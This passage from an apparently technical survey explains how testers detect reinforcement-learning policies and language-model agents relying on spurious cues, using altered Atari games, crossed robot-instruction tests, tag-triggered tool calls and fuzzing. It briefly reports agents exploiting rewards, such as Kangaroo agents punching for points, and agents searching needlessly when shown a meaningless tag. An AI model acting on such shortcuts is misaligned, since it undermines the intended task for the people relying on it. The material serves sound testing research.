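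The shortcut assumes that each feature contributes roughly independently to the return. It also looks for one subset of features to use throughout the episode, which would not suit the traffic task. To distinguish a cue from the feature that matters, it needs episodes in which the correlation between them changes. De Haan and colleagues' misleading feature was the previous action, and that correlation changes as soon as the policy's own actions replace the expert's. In the taxi task, the description would keep predicting the destination no matter how many ordinary episodes the program ran, so the tester would have to run the search in alternative environments.

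For most testers, the practical approach is to list the suspected cues and, for each one, train a reference policy that can't see it. If several cues accompany the right answer, the tester should also train a reference that can't see any of them. Otherwise, a parcel cart that can't see the sticker's colour might learn to use the sticker's shape, and would then fail along with the original policy when a new supplier changed both.

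Changing one feature at a time can miss faults that appear only when two features change together. For example, a cart might read the code when the print is sharp but use the sticker when the print is faint. It could have learned to read faint print, but every code in training was sharp. If the tester changes only the sticker, the cart reads the code and goes to the right bay. If the tester only makes the print fainter, the cart uses the sticker, which still matches the code, so it goes to the right bay again. It goes to the wrong bay only when both change. Testing all pairs of features would catch this fault, and the last column of the table shows how much testing that would take, but a tester who suspects faint print could just try it with the wrong stickers.

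### Work since 2022

ReCCoVER seems to have no published replication or direct extension, although a full search of the papers that cite it might find one. *Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, 2023) describes ReCCoVER as part of the earlier stages of Gajcin's doctoral research, before she chose a different main topic. A counterfactual explanation describes how a situation would have to change for the agent to choose another action.

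*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) finds such explanations by searching for a short sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would make the desired choice. The search favours actions that the agent is likely to take and outcomes that are likely to occur. A state that the agent can reach is certainly possible, which ReCCoVER's novelty filter does not guarantee. But reachability would be too strict a filter for alternative environments, because it would exclude changes that the parcel cart cannot cause, such as a new supplier changing the colour of a sticker.

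*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) intervenes on a trained policy's actions instead of its features. The method adds random disturbances to the actions, records how the total reward changes, and uses these records to learn a simpler causal model of why the policy succeeds or fails. The paper reports that this revealed biases and failure modes in tasks that included robot table tennis. Applied to the parcel cart, the method could show that reward depends on the choice of bay, but the tester would still have to change the sticker to find out what the choice depends on.

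*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes the automatic detection and correction of spurious correlations as underexplored. Its method, COMET, aims to extract a readable causal model of a simulated environment, which an agent could use to focus on the features that matter. In Pong, such a model could separate the ball's movement from the opponent's paddle movement. Because the model would describe the game and not the policy, a tester would still need to run an existing policy with the ball and paddle moving independently to see which one it follows.

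## Testing on altered tasks and with misplaced cues

ReCCoVER sets the features in a short list one at a time, which isn't practical for many larger policies. A typical Atari agent receives four recent frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and a language-model agent receives text, which has no fixed list of features. A tester can instead change something a person would recognize, such as the colour of a paddle or a tag in front of a question, and see how the policy's behaviour changes.

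The main difficulty is that a policy can fail on a changed task because it lacks skill, even if it acts for the right reasons. If a tester moves the parcel cart to a warehouse with narrower aisles and the cart hits the shelves, the tester can't tell from the crashes whether the policy relies on stickers.

A tester can make the changed task easier than the original, so that if the policy fails, lack of skill is a less likely explanation. People can play both versions to check that the new one is easier. The tester can also misplace the cue so that a policy following it makes a particular mistake, then count how often the policy makes it.

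### Easier versions of Atari games

Earlier tests of Atari agents on changed games mostly made the games harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, mainly made them easier and compared the agents with people. The games' source code is not public, so their suite, HackAtari, changes values in the game's memory while it runs. In the lazy-opponent version that exposed the Pong agents, for example, the program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still.

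The researchers tested six deep-network algorithms on 17 games, although one algorithm had trained agents for only 12 of them. The agents had trained only on the original games. The paper lists 32 altered versions, although it gives the total as 30 in one place. Every algorithm did significantly worse on the altered games overall, but IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, still scored above expert human level on average.

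For the human study, the researchers chose 15 games with one variation each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Of the 160 people who completed the study, 128 remained after exclusions, though the paper gives the number as 134 elsewhere.

The altered games can offer more or fewer points than the originals, so raw scores are not directly comparable. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract $R$, the score of an agent that plays at random, from each player's score $M$:

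$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the altered version stops all the cars. PPO agents' scores fell from 31 points to 7.56, while people's scores rose from 17.74 to 35.83. Random play scored 0 in the original game and 0.53 in the altered one. After subtracting these random-play scores, the agents' score fell by 77% and people's rose by 99%.

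The table gives scores for seven of the 15 games. Each score is the average of the middle half of an agent's or person's results, which limits the effect of unusual episodes.

| Game and alteration | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
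| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player's character red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep-network algorithms generally did worse. Agents that used decision trees, like the concept-bottleneck agent in Pong, lost less than 30% of their score on nine games. People improved on 13 games, did slightly worse on Bank Heist, and did clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man.

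The training algorithm can affect whether an agent comes to depend on a cue, even in the same game. Against Pong's lazy opponent, agents trained with five of the six algorithms ended with scores between −13 and −18, but the IMPALA agent's score fell only from 9 to 6.

### Other explanations for the drops

For the human study, the researchers picked alterations that they expected people to handle well and that most agents had already handled badly, so these counts don't estimate how often agents fail on easier games in general.

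Subtracting the score for random play can also turn a higher score into a drop. IMPALA's raw score in Bowling rose from 45 to 62, but the score for random play rose from 63 to 90, so Bowling is one of the 10 games on which IMPALA lost more than half its adjusted score. Testing an agent that can't beat random play in the original game reveals little about what the agent relies on.

The human results have weaknesses too. Everyone played the altered version last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A control group that played the original game twice would have shown how much. In Kangaroo and Frostbite, people's scores rose more than fivefold, which is probably too much to come from practice alone. But in Boxing, people scored below random play on both versions, so their small improvement is poor evidence that the altered game is easier.

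Blüml and colleagues define a simplification as a change that doesn't lower people's performance. The new Ms. Pac-Man maze doesn't fit this definition, since people lost 37% on the same measure. The researchers suggest that fatigue may have contributed, because most players' scores had begun to fall before they saw the new maze. PPO agents lost 98%, much more than people did, but some of their loss may reflect a harder task.

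Even when a game really is easier, a lower score doesn't prove that the agent relied on a spurious correlation. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. The paper reports that agents concentrated on fighting enemies instead of rescuing the baby. With the monkeys removed, the agents lost their main source of points and scored nothing. The designers may have wanted players to rescue the baby, but the original game rewarded punching, so this looks more like a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour than a spurious correlation.

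Colour changes raise a different problem, because an agent that has never seen a red paddle may fail to recognize it. The same study includes agents that see only the shapes and positions of objects. Their scores barely changed when the researchers recoloured the objects, staying at 96 in Boxing and going from 259 to 256 in Breakout. These agents serve as reference policies by showing that a trained agent can play the recoloured games. The ordinary agents therefore failed because of how they used colour. It remains unclear whether they failed to recognize the objects or recognized them and chose the wrong actions.

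Reference policies of this kind are a better comparison than people for finding out what a policy relies on. People already know that a stationary car is safe to walk past, but an agent trained only on moving cars has had no chance to learn this.

A tester can narrow down why an agent fails by trying several alterations of the same game. PPO and IMPALA both played the original Freeway almost perfectly. One altered version stops all the cars, and another stops them at the edge. PPO scored 8 on the first and 39 on the second, while IMPALA scored 35 and 11, so neither "the agent can't cross without moving traffic" nor "the agent can't cope with change" describes both agents.

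Very small changes are useful because they don't change the game's difficulty or general appearance. In Space Invaders, moving the shields by one pixel reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them by three pixels reduced it to 475. PPO scored slightly higher on the one-pixel version than on the original. The DQN agent evidently depended on the exact position of the shields, or on a sequence of moves that worked only with the shields in that position.

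A large drop in performance on an easier version of the task is therefore good evidence that a policy has learned something narrower than the task. If the same change might occur in deployment, the drop is reason enough not to release the policy. But to find out which cue caused the failure, the tester needs a test where relying on that cue leads to a recognizable mistake.

### Crossing an instruction with a visual cue

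The parcel cart's crossed test has this property, because each sticker indicates one of the three wrong bays. Suppose a cart misdelivers six of the 20 relabelled parcels. If the errors had nothing to do with the stickers and were equally likely to end at any wrong bay, about two of the six would go to the sticker's bay, and the chance of all six going there would be (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729. The destinations therefore provide evidence about whether the cart follows the stickers, beyond what the failure rate provides.

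Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, used crossed tests on vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. These policies learned from demonstrations instead of reward, but the same test works for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Each experiment had two tasks, A and B, and a visual cue that always accompanied its task in training. The tester then swaps the cues:

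$$\text{training: } (T_A, Z_A),\ (T_B, Z_B) \qquad\qquad \text{crossed: } (T_A, Z_B),\ (T_B, Z_A)$$

Here $T$ is the instruction and $Z$ is the cue. In one simulated experiment, the robot had to place a cube on a mat to its left or right. The background was brown in every left-hand demonstration and white in every right-hand one. A crossed trial might combine a brown background with an instruction to place the cube on the right. The policy has seen that background and that instruction before, but not together.

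For crossed trials, the researchers report the success rate and the shortcut rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot attempts the cue's task instead of the instructed one. In the cube experiment, each task used a different arm, so they could identify the attempted task by which gripper closed nearest the cube. A trial can't count as both a success and a shortcut, and the remaining trials are failures of another kind.

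They also tested a remedy called task scrubbing, which adds a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the policy's visual features. Normally, training would adjust those features to make the classifier more accurate. Task scrubbing reverses that part of the adjustment, so the features change in ways that make the classifier less accurate. The instruction then becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the visual features.

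The table shows results before and after scrubbing. π₀, π₀.₅ and SmolVLA are robot policies, and SmolVLA-V1 is a variant of SmolVLA built on a different vision-language model. The simulation results are averages over three training runs, while each real-robot result comes from a single run.

| Policy | Setting and cue | Success, matched trials | Success, crossed trials | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
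| π₀ | Simulation, camera angle | 70% → 69% | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| π₀.₅ | Simulation, camera angle | 66% → 45% | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |
| SmolVLA | Simulation, camera angle | 62% → 74% | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% |
| SmolVLA | Simulation, background colour | 98% → 95% | 5% → 86% | 0% → 0% |
| SmolVLA | Real robot, cup colour | 95% → 95% | 77.5% → 95% | 0% → 2.5% |
| SmolVLA | Real robot, cup colour and towel | 100% → 97.5% | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% |
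| SmolVLA-V1 | Real robot, cup colour and towel | 100% → 97.5% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

Before scrubbing, π₀ followed the camera angle in 99% of crossed trials, which is strong evidence that the camera angle determined which task the policy attempted. But a shortcut rate needs to be compared with chance, especially when there are only two tasks. A policy that picked a task at random would attempt the cue's task in about half the crossed trials, so a rate of 45% is much weaker evidence of a shortcut than 99%. Matched trials help distinguish random choice from a shortcut, because a policy choosing at random would also fail about half of those.

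SmolVLA's results show that a spurious cue can harm a policy even when its shortcut rate is zero. With the background cue, it succeeded in 98% of matched trials but only 5% of crossed ones, and it never attempted the cue's task. Its actions must have changed with the background, because nothing else in the task changed. Perhaps the conflicting signals produced movements that completed neither task. Scrubbing raised its success on crossed trials to 86%, which also suggests that the cue was interfering. A tester should therefore look at both the gap between matched and crossed success, which shows whether the cue matters, and the shortcut rate, which shows whether the policy does what the cue indicates.

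Policies trained on the same demonstrations can differ in how much they rely on spurious cues. On the real robot, with cup colour and a background towel as cues, SmolVLA followed the cues in 27.5% of crossed trials and SmolVLA-V1 in all of them. Results can also vary between training runs of the same model. With the camera-angle cue, scrubbing worked for π₀.₅ in two of three runs, but the policy from the third run still followed the cue about 90% of the time. A tester therefore has to check the policy that will be released.

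Scrubbing may work somewhat less well than the published results suggest. Gerigk and colleagues chose how strongly to scrub each model using crossed trials from one training run, and they say that choosing this from matched trials alone is still an open problem. If a developer uses a crossed test to tune a remedy, the tester needs new crossings for an independent check, preferably with a different cue.

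Running a robot through hundreds of trials is slow, so the researchers also developed a measure called the action margin, which needs only the first camera image and the instruction. Let $h$ be the policy's internal representation of its next actions in a crossed trial. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ and $c_{\text{cue}}$ be its average representations in the two matched situations, one with the same instruction and the other with the same cue. Then

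$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

If the two averages are 10 units apart, and $h$ is 8 units from the task's average and 4 from the cue's, the margin is 0.4. A positive margin means the planned actions are closer to those for the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera setting, ranking policies by margin gave much the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

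The margin could help a team decide which policies to test first, but it can't replace the trials. In another experiment, the researchers trained policies to pay less attention to images. The instruction then accounted for more than 90% of the combined influence of instruction and cue in every model, by a second internal measure. π₀ still followed the cue in 68% of crossed trials.

### Asking each question with and without the cue

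For language-model agents, a tester can add a cue to a question or remove it without changing anything else. Yang and colleagues, whose agents learned to search the web when they saw a meaningless tag, measure the effect by asking every test question twice:

$$\Delta\text{Tool} = \hat{\pi}(T \mid q, a) - \hat{\pi}(T \mid q)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the share of questions on which the agent used tool $T$, with the cue $a$ on the left and without it on the right. The mathematics problems don't need web search, so a rise in searches on them is a sign of spurious reliance on the cue. The table below gives the results for the web-index tag, "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]". The agents trained on mathematics questions from DeepMath but not on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

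| Agent | DeepMath searches, with / without tag | ΔTool | GSM8K searches, with / without tag | ΔTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% / 0.4% | −0.2 | 0.1% / 0.0% | +0.1 |
| Trained without the tag | 2.1% / 2.4% | −0.3 | 1.5% / 0.1% | +1.4 |
| Trained with the tag on factual questions | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 |

For the agent trained with the tag, the calculation on DeepMath is 22.6 − 2.7 = 19.9 percentage points. The other two agents are useful because a tag that mentions a web index might encourage searches even if training had never linked the two. Subtracting the effect on the agent trained without the tag gives

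$$19.9 - (-0.3) = 20.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 39.2 - 1.4 = 37.8$$

for DeepMath and GSM8K. Almost all of the extra searching therefore came from training with the tag.

The same subtraction helps to interpret changes in accuracy. The WEB_INDEX tag hardly affected DeepMath accuracy, which was 53.4% with the tag and 54.0% without it. The instruction about formatting the final answer lowered DeepMath accuracy more, from 57.4% to 48.8% in agents trained with the instruction, a loss of 8.6 points. But agents trained without the instruction also lost 5.2 points when the researchers added it, so only 3.4 points of the loss are specific to the agents trained with it. On GSM8K, the agents trained with the instruction lost 11.8 points, and those trained without it lost nothing.

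The paired test should therefore include an agent trained without the cue. Otherwise, the tester would overestimate the harm the formatting instruction does on DeepMath.

### Which cues the agents learned to follow

When the researchers attached code-like cues to the mathematics questions, they found little sign of the reverse problem, in which agents run Python on factual questions. They suspected this was because the agents had learned the factual task but not the mathematics task. During training, accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

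Another possible explanation was that the code cues suggested Python less strongly than the search cues suggested searching. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues put the code cues on factual questions and the search cues on mathematics, then trained new agents. The table shows the range of ΔTool, in percentage points, across three cues and two test sets.

| Type of cue | On factual questions in training: extra searches on mathematics | On mathematics questions in training: extra Python use on factual questions |
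|---|---|---|
| Resembles web search | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Resembles code | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

The agents relied strongly on a cue only when they had mastered a tool and the cue suggested that tool. They learned to search well, but a code cue paired with searching had little effect. Search cues also had little effect when paired with mathematics, which the agents had not learned well.

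Among the smaller numbers, the +5.2 comes from a cue that raised Python use by 4.1 points even in agents that had never trained with it, so training added only about one point. The +3.5 comes from a cue that lowered searches by 2.2 points in agents trained without it. The difference is 5.7 points, so the mismatched cue may have had a modest effect after all.

The link with competence is plausible, but the evidence comes from two tasks that differ in many other ways, with one training run per condition. A more direct test would measure ΔTool for one agent at several points in its training. If competence makes reliance possible, ΔTool should rise as the agent improves at the task. Until then, testers should not assume that a clean result early in training will hold after the agent has improved. The results also suggest starting with cues whose wording fits a tool that the agent uses well.

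A few exceptions in the training data may not prevent reliance. The researchers varied the share of cue-bearing training questions that were factual, using the formatting instruction as the cue:

| Share of cue-bearing questions that were factual | ΔTool, DeepMath | ΔTool, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
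| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The language-model agent still searched unnecessarily after training in which the cue accompanied the wrong kind of question 20% of the time. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. One difference is that a CoinRun agent misses its reward if it ignores the coin, while a language-model agent can search needlessly and still earn full reward for a correct answer. A tester who finds exceptions in the training records also needs to know whether following the cue reduced the agent's reward in those cases.

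### Evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce reliance

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. They asked language models mathematics and logic questions, then repeated the questions with a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. On nine-digit addition, the hint lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 99.8% to 82.6%. It lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, whose training included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, only from 99.6% to 97.8%.

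They also replaced the models' written reasoning with random reasoning to see whether the answers depended on it. Ideally, the reasoning affects the answer and the hint does not. Ordinary language models met this standard on 30% of model and dataset combinations. The figure was 50% for models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, and 83% for both DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training relied almost entirely on reinforcement learning.

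Fu and colleagues judged each change with McNemar's test, which suits paired questions because it counts only those whose result changed. Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 questions correctly without a hint and 430 with one. If the hint turned 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(30 - 10)^2}{30 + 10} = 10$$

If the hint had no effect, a value above 6.63 would occur only about 1% of the time. The same scores on two separate sets of 500 questions would give a statistic of about 3.8, just short of significance even at the 5% level. Pairing therefore makes a test much more sensitive without more testing. But it doesn't account for differences between training runs, so a significant result applies to the model tested and not necessarily to another trained the same way.

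The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of cue. Yang and colleagues linked a cue to a useful tool in the training data, while Fu and colleagues added a hint that, as far as their experiments show, training had not made useful. Reinforcement learning may strengthen a model's response to cues that help it earn reward and weaken its response to other cues. Fu and colleagues also measured only accuracy. Counting the wrong answers that matched the hinted answer would have helped show whether models followed the hint or were merely distracted by it.

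### Penalizing unnecessary tool calls

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to make needless searches costly. During training, a second language model looks at each tool call and judges whether a competent model could have answered the question without that tool. The agent's total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,n$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $n$ is the number of unnecessary calls. A correct answer earns 1 without a needless search and 0.5 with one. With three needless searches it earns −0.5, which is less than a wrong answer with none.

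Agents trained with this reward searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, no matter which of the three search cues the researchers attached. On GSM8K problems with the WEB_INDEX tag, accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% for the agent trained with the tag but without the penalty.

If the judge wrongly classified useful searches as unnecessary, the penalty could teach the agent to avoid searching even when it didn't know the answer. The published results for this remedy cover only mathematics, where an agent that had stopped searching altogether would also have a search rate of zero. A tester would have to run the repaired agent on factual questions, with and without the cue, to check whether it still searches when it needs to.

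## Searching for failures when no cue is suspected

In a crossed test, the tester misplaces a suspected cue. A tester who doesn't suspect any cue can have a program search for situations in which the trained policy fails, then work back from the failures to their causes.

Each test usually starts from a configuration, a list of numbers that sets up one episode. For a parking agent, the list might contain the goal slot, the car's starting position and the slots that other cars occupy. The policy runs from there, and a fixed rule chosen by the tester determines whether it failed, for example by hitting another car. The rule doesn't have to concern accidents. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) searches for episodes in which a team of agents shares its reward unequally. For language-model agents, a tester could search for needless tool calls.

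If a policy fails once in 2,000 episodes, random testing needs an average of 2,000 runs to find each failure. Search-based testing tries to reduce that number by using the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Fuzzing, a term from software testing, means generating large numbers of tests automatically, often by making small changes to earlier ones. Model checking, which examines a formal model of the task, can also guide the search.

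### One search loop, step by step

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe an early example called STARLA. It is a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters promising candidates over several generations. Each candidate is a whole episode, stored as a list of states and actions.

1. **Candidates.** The program runs the agent from random starting states and stores the episodes. It stored 1,500 for Cart-Pole.
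2. **Predicted failure.** The program scores each episode on its total reward, its predicted probability of failure, and how clearly the agent preferred its chosen actions to the next-best ones. A random forest makes the prediction from the groups of states that the episode visited, as in the SMARLA monitor. Episodes with low reward, a high predicted probability of failure or narrow preferences are more likely to produce the next generation.
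3. **Combination.** The program joins the start of one episode to the end of another at a point where the agent's Q-values are nearly the same. It doesn't run the result, which saves time but can produce an episode that could never happen.
4. **Mutation.** The program slightly changes one state, such as the angle of the pole, and runs the agent from there.
5. **Execution.** After up to ten generations, the program runs the surviving episodes to see which ones really fail. If the agent departs from the stored actions, the program shows it the stored state in place of the real one, and drops the episode if that doesn't help.

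The predicted probability of failure is useful because a dangerous episode can have a high reward. For example, a car that ignores stop signs may be rewarded for arriving sooner.

In Cart-Pole, STARLA found 2,367 failures and random testing found 1,789 with the same number of executed episodes. In Mountain Car, they found 466 and 390. But these agents failed often, in 33% of randomly tested Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of Mountain Car episodes, so the results are weak evidence of how well STARLA finds rare failures. Some of the failures STARLA found also happened while the agent was seeing a substituted state.

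A search can expose reliance on a spurious cue only if it can vary that cue separately from the feature the policy should use. If a simulated warehouse chooses each parcel's sticker from its code, as the labelling machine did, even a good search will find the colour-reading cart failing only for unrelated reasons, such as a jammed wheel. If the simulator chooses codes and stickers independently, three-quarters of random parcels are mismatched and the fault shows up at once. A tester can therefore help the search without naming a cue, by letting features that were correlated in training vary independently.

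### Agents that rarely fail

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) introduces Prior Random Testing, which uses no information from the policy or its rewards. The tester states which value of each feature makes the task hardest. The program then spreads its tests evenly but tries the hard values early.

The program chooses each new test to fill the largest gap left by earlier ones. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0.3 and 0.8. The midpoint between them, 0.55, is 0.25 away from the nearest test, while 0 is 0.3 away, so the next test uses a value near 0. Extreme values therefore come up early, which suits Cart-Pole, where extreme starting speeds and angles are the hardest. In Mountain Car the hardest start is at rest in the valley, near the middle of the range, so the program swaps the middle with the edges to test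 middle values early. With several features, it first chooses a value for the feature with the largest gap. It then repeats the calculation for the others, using only earlier tests close to the value it has just chosen.

Lin and colleagues tried this on well-trained agents. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Prior Random Testing |
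|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. MDPFuzz, which uses rewards to choose which tests to alter, needed fewer tests only in Mountain Car, where low-reward starting points surround the failures. Its count of 96 tests excludes 2,000 preparatory runs. In Cart-Pole, every passing test earns the same reward, so rewards can't help the fuzzer choose which ones to alter.

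Difficulty is a poor guide to whether a policy relies on a spurious cue, because a parcel with the wrong sticker is no harder to deliver than any other. Lin and colleagues found that agents trained with different algorithms tended to fail in clusters of hard configurations, but also had scattered failures elsewhere. A tester worried about cues should look closely at the scattered failures, which the method finds only because it spreads its tests evenly.

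### Many failures or many kinds of failure

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) ran random testing and five fuzzers for 12 hours each on three simulated tasks, and repeated every run five times. It counted a failure only if a second, more reliable policy succeeded from the same start, the same precaution as ReCCoVER's reference policies.

In Kang and colleagues' comparison, MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task, but random testing found nearly as many in Mountain Car (5,731 versus 5,861). MDPFuzz did much worse in Lin and colleagues' comparison, partly because they counted the tests run before the first failure, while Kang and colleagues counted all the failures found in 12 hours. Kang and colleagues also used an updated version of MDPFuzz.

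The table shows the results for CARLA, a driving simulator. The last column gives the number of groups the researchers found when they clustered the failures by how the car moved.

| Method | Failures found | Groups of similar behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 188 | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 157 | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 77 | 8.4 |

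For a tester looking for unknown cues, ten kinds of failure are probably more useful than a hundred extra copies of one kind. MDPFuzz did worst here on variety of failures, but the ranking is uncertain because the standard deviation of its count was 55% of the average. The fuzzers also found failures from almost entirely different starting points, which is a good reason to run more than one.

### Predicting failures before running them

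One run in a detailed simulator can take tens of seconds, so a search that executes every candidate configuration is slow. Surrogate-assisted testing trains a faster surrogate model to predict which configurations will make the agent fail, and executes only those most likely to do so. INDAGO, an earlier method, trained its surrogate on a log of the agent's training, using the configuration of each episode and whether the agent failed.

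Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, also use what happened at each step. Their surrogate is a world model, which learns to predict the next observation, the agent's next action, whether the episode ends and whether it ends in failure. For a new configuration, it generates several imagined episodes and gives each one a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \left[\prod_{i<t}(1-d_i)\right] d_t\, y_t$$

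Here $d_t$ is the predicted probability that an episode which has lasted until step $t$ ends there, and $y_t$ is the predicted probability that such an ending is a failure. Suppose an episode has a 20% chance of ending at the first step, with a 90% chance of failure if it does, and otherwise ends at the second step, with a 10% chance of failure. The score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The program averages the scores and uses them only to rank configurations.

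The researchers tested agents for parking, humanoid control and DonkeyCar, a driving simulator. Each method could run 50 configurations. The best versions of DreamTest found an average of 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures on the three tasks, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best versions of earlier surrogates. The difference on the humanoid task was not statistically significant. Methods without this kind of surrogate-guided search found an average of at most 5.7, 4.0 and 0.7 new failures.

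One warning Xu and colleagues give about earlier evaluations is that failure labels become outdated, because a log records what the agent did during training and the agent may have improved since. When they reran logged configurations with the final agents, the result changed for 2.0% of parking tests, 7.9% of humanoid tests and 10.0% of DonkeyCar tests. The parking figure is small because failures were rare to begin with, but about 60% of the recorded parking failures now passed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the same configuration can give different results in different runs.

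A search that starts from known failures may also just find them again. On DonkeyCar, a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures already in the log. Ranking a fresh pool of candidates found 12.2 new ones. A tester should therefore rerun old failures with the final policy and exclude exact copies from the count.

DreamTest can also miss failures caused by spurious correlations, because its search uses an imitation of the policy learned from the log instead of querying the real policy. If every logged parcel has a matching sticker, an imitation that reads codes fits the log as well as one that reads colours. The imagined cart might then deliver mismatched parcels correctly, and the search would miss the configurations on which the real cart fails. Xu and colleagues list querying the real policy as future work.

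### From a failure to a cue

Even if a reference policy shows that the task was possible, a failure found this way may reflect bad luck or a lack of skill rather than reliance on a spurious correlation. Kang and colleagues examined a few falls of a simulated two-legged robot and found that in one group the robot fell forwards from an unstable stance at low speed, while in another it fell backwards after failing to recover its balance. These descriptions of what went wrong are useful, but neither identifies a misleading cue.

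Retraining on the failures without finding their cause can lead to more failures. After Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on failures from CureFuzz, random testing found 6,502 failures in 12 hours, up from 4,399 before retraining.

A tester can trace failures to a cue by grouping them, finding the smallest change that removes each one, and looking for a feature that these changes share. Suppose a search of the simulated warehouse varies the code, sticker, weight, lighting and floor separately, and finds 60 failed deliveries. The tester first reruns all 60, and eight succeed. Those eight probably failed because of jammed wheels, which have only a 1% chance of recurring. Of the other 52 parcels, 40 went to the wrong bay and 12 never arrived because the cart slid on the floor.

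One of the 40 was a heavy parcel with code A and a blue sticker, which the cart carried over a wet floor under lamplight. The tester changes one feature at a time:

| Change to the failed test | Cart goes to | Right bay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | A | Fails |
| Light parcel | B | A | Fails |
| Daylight | B | A | Fails |
| Dry floor | B | A | Fails |
| Red sticker | A | A | Succeeds |
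| Code B | B | B | Succeeds |

Changing either the sticker or the code removes the failure, because each change makes the two match again. The cart's destinations show that it follows the sticker. It went to a different bay when the sticker changed, but still went to bay B when the code changed, because that change only made bay B the correct destination.

Applying the same procedure to the other 39 wrong deliveries gives the same result with different colours. Grouping them by destination would have produced four groups that all had the same cause, and Xu and colleagues caution that groups of similar behaviour are only a proxy for causes. For the 12 parcels that never arrived, either drying the floor or lightening the load removes the failure. A reference cart that reads the codes also slides in the same conditions, so there is no reason to suspect a cue.

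With 20 features, the tester can save time by restoring half of them at a time. If a single feature causes the failure, this finds it in about five runs instead of up to 20. A failure that needs two unusual features together, such as faint print and a wrong sticker, disappears when either one is restored, so the tester should then test them as a pair.

The tester now suspects the sticker and can check this by changing the stickers on new parcels. The 40 original parcels are a poor basis for estimating how often the cart fails, because the search selected parcels on which it failed.

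### Triggers that an attacker planted

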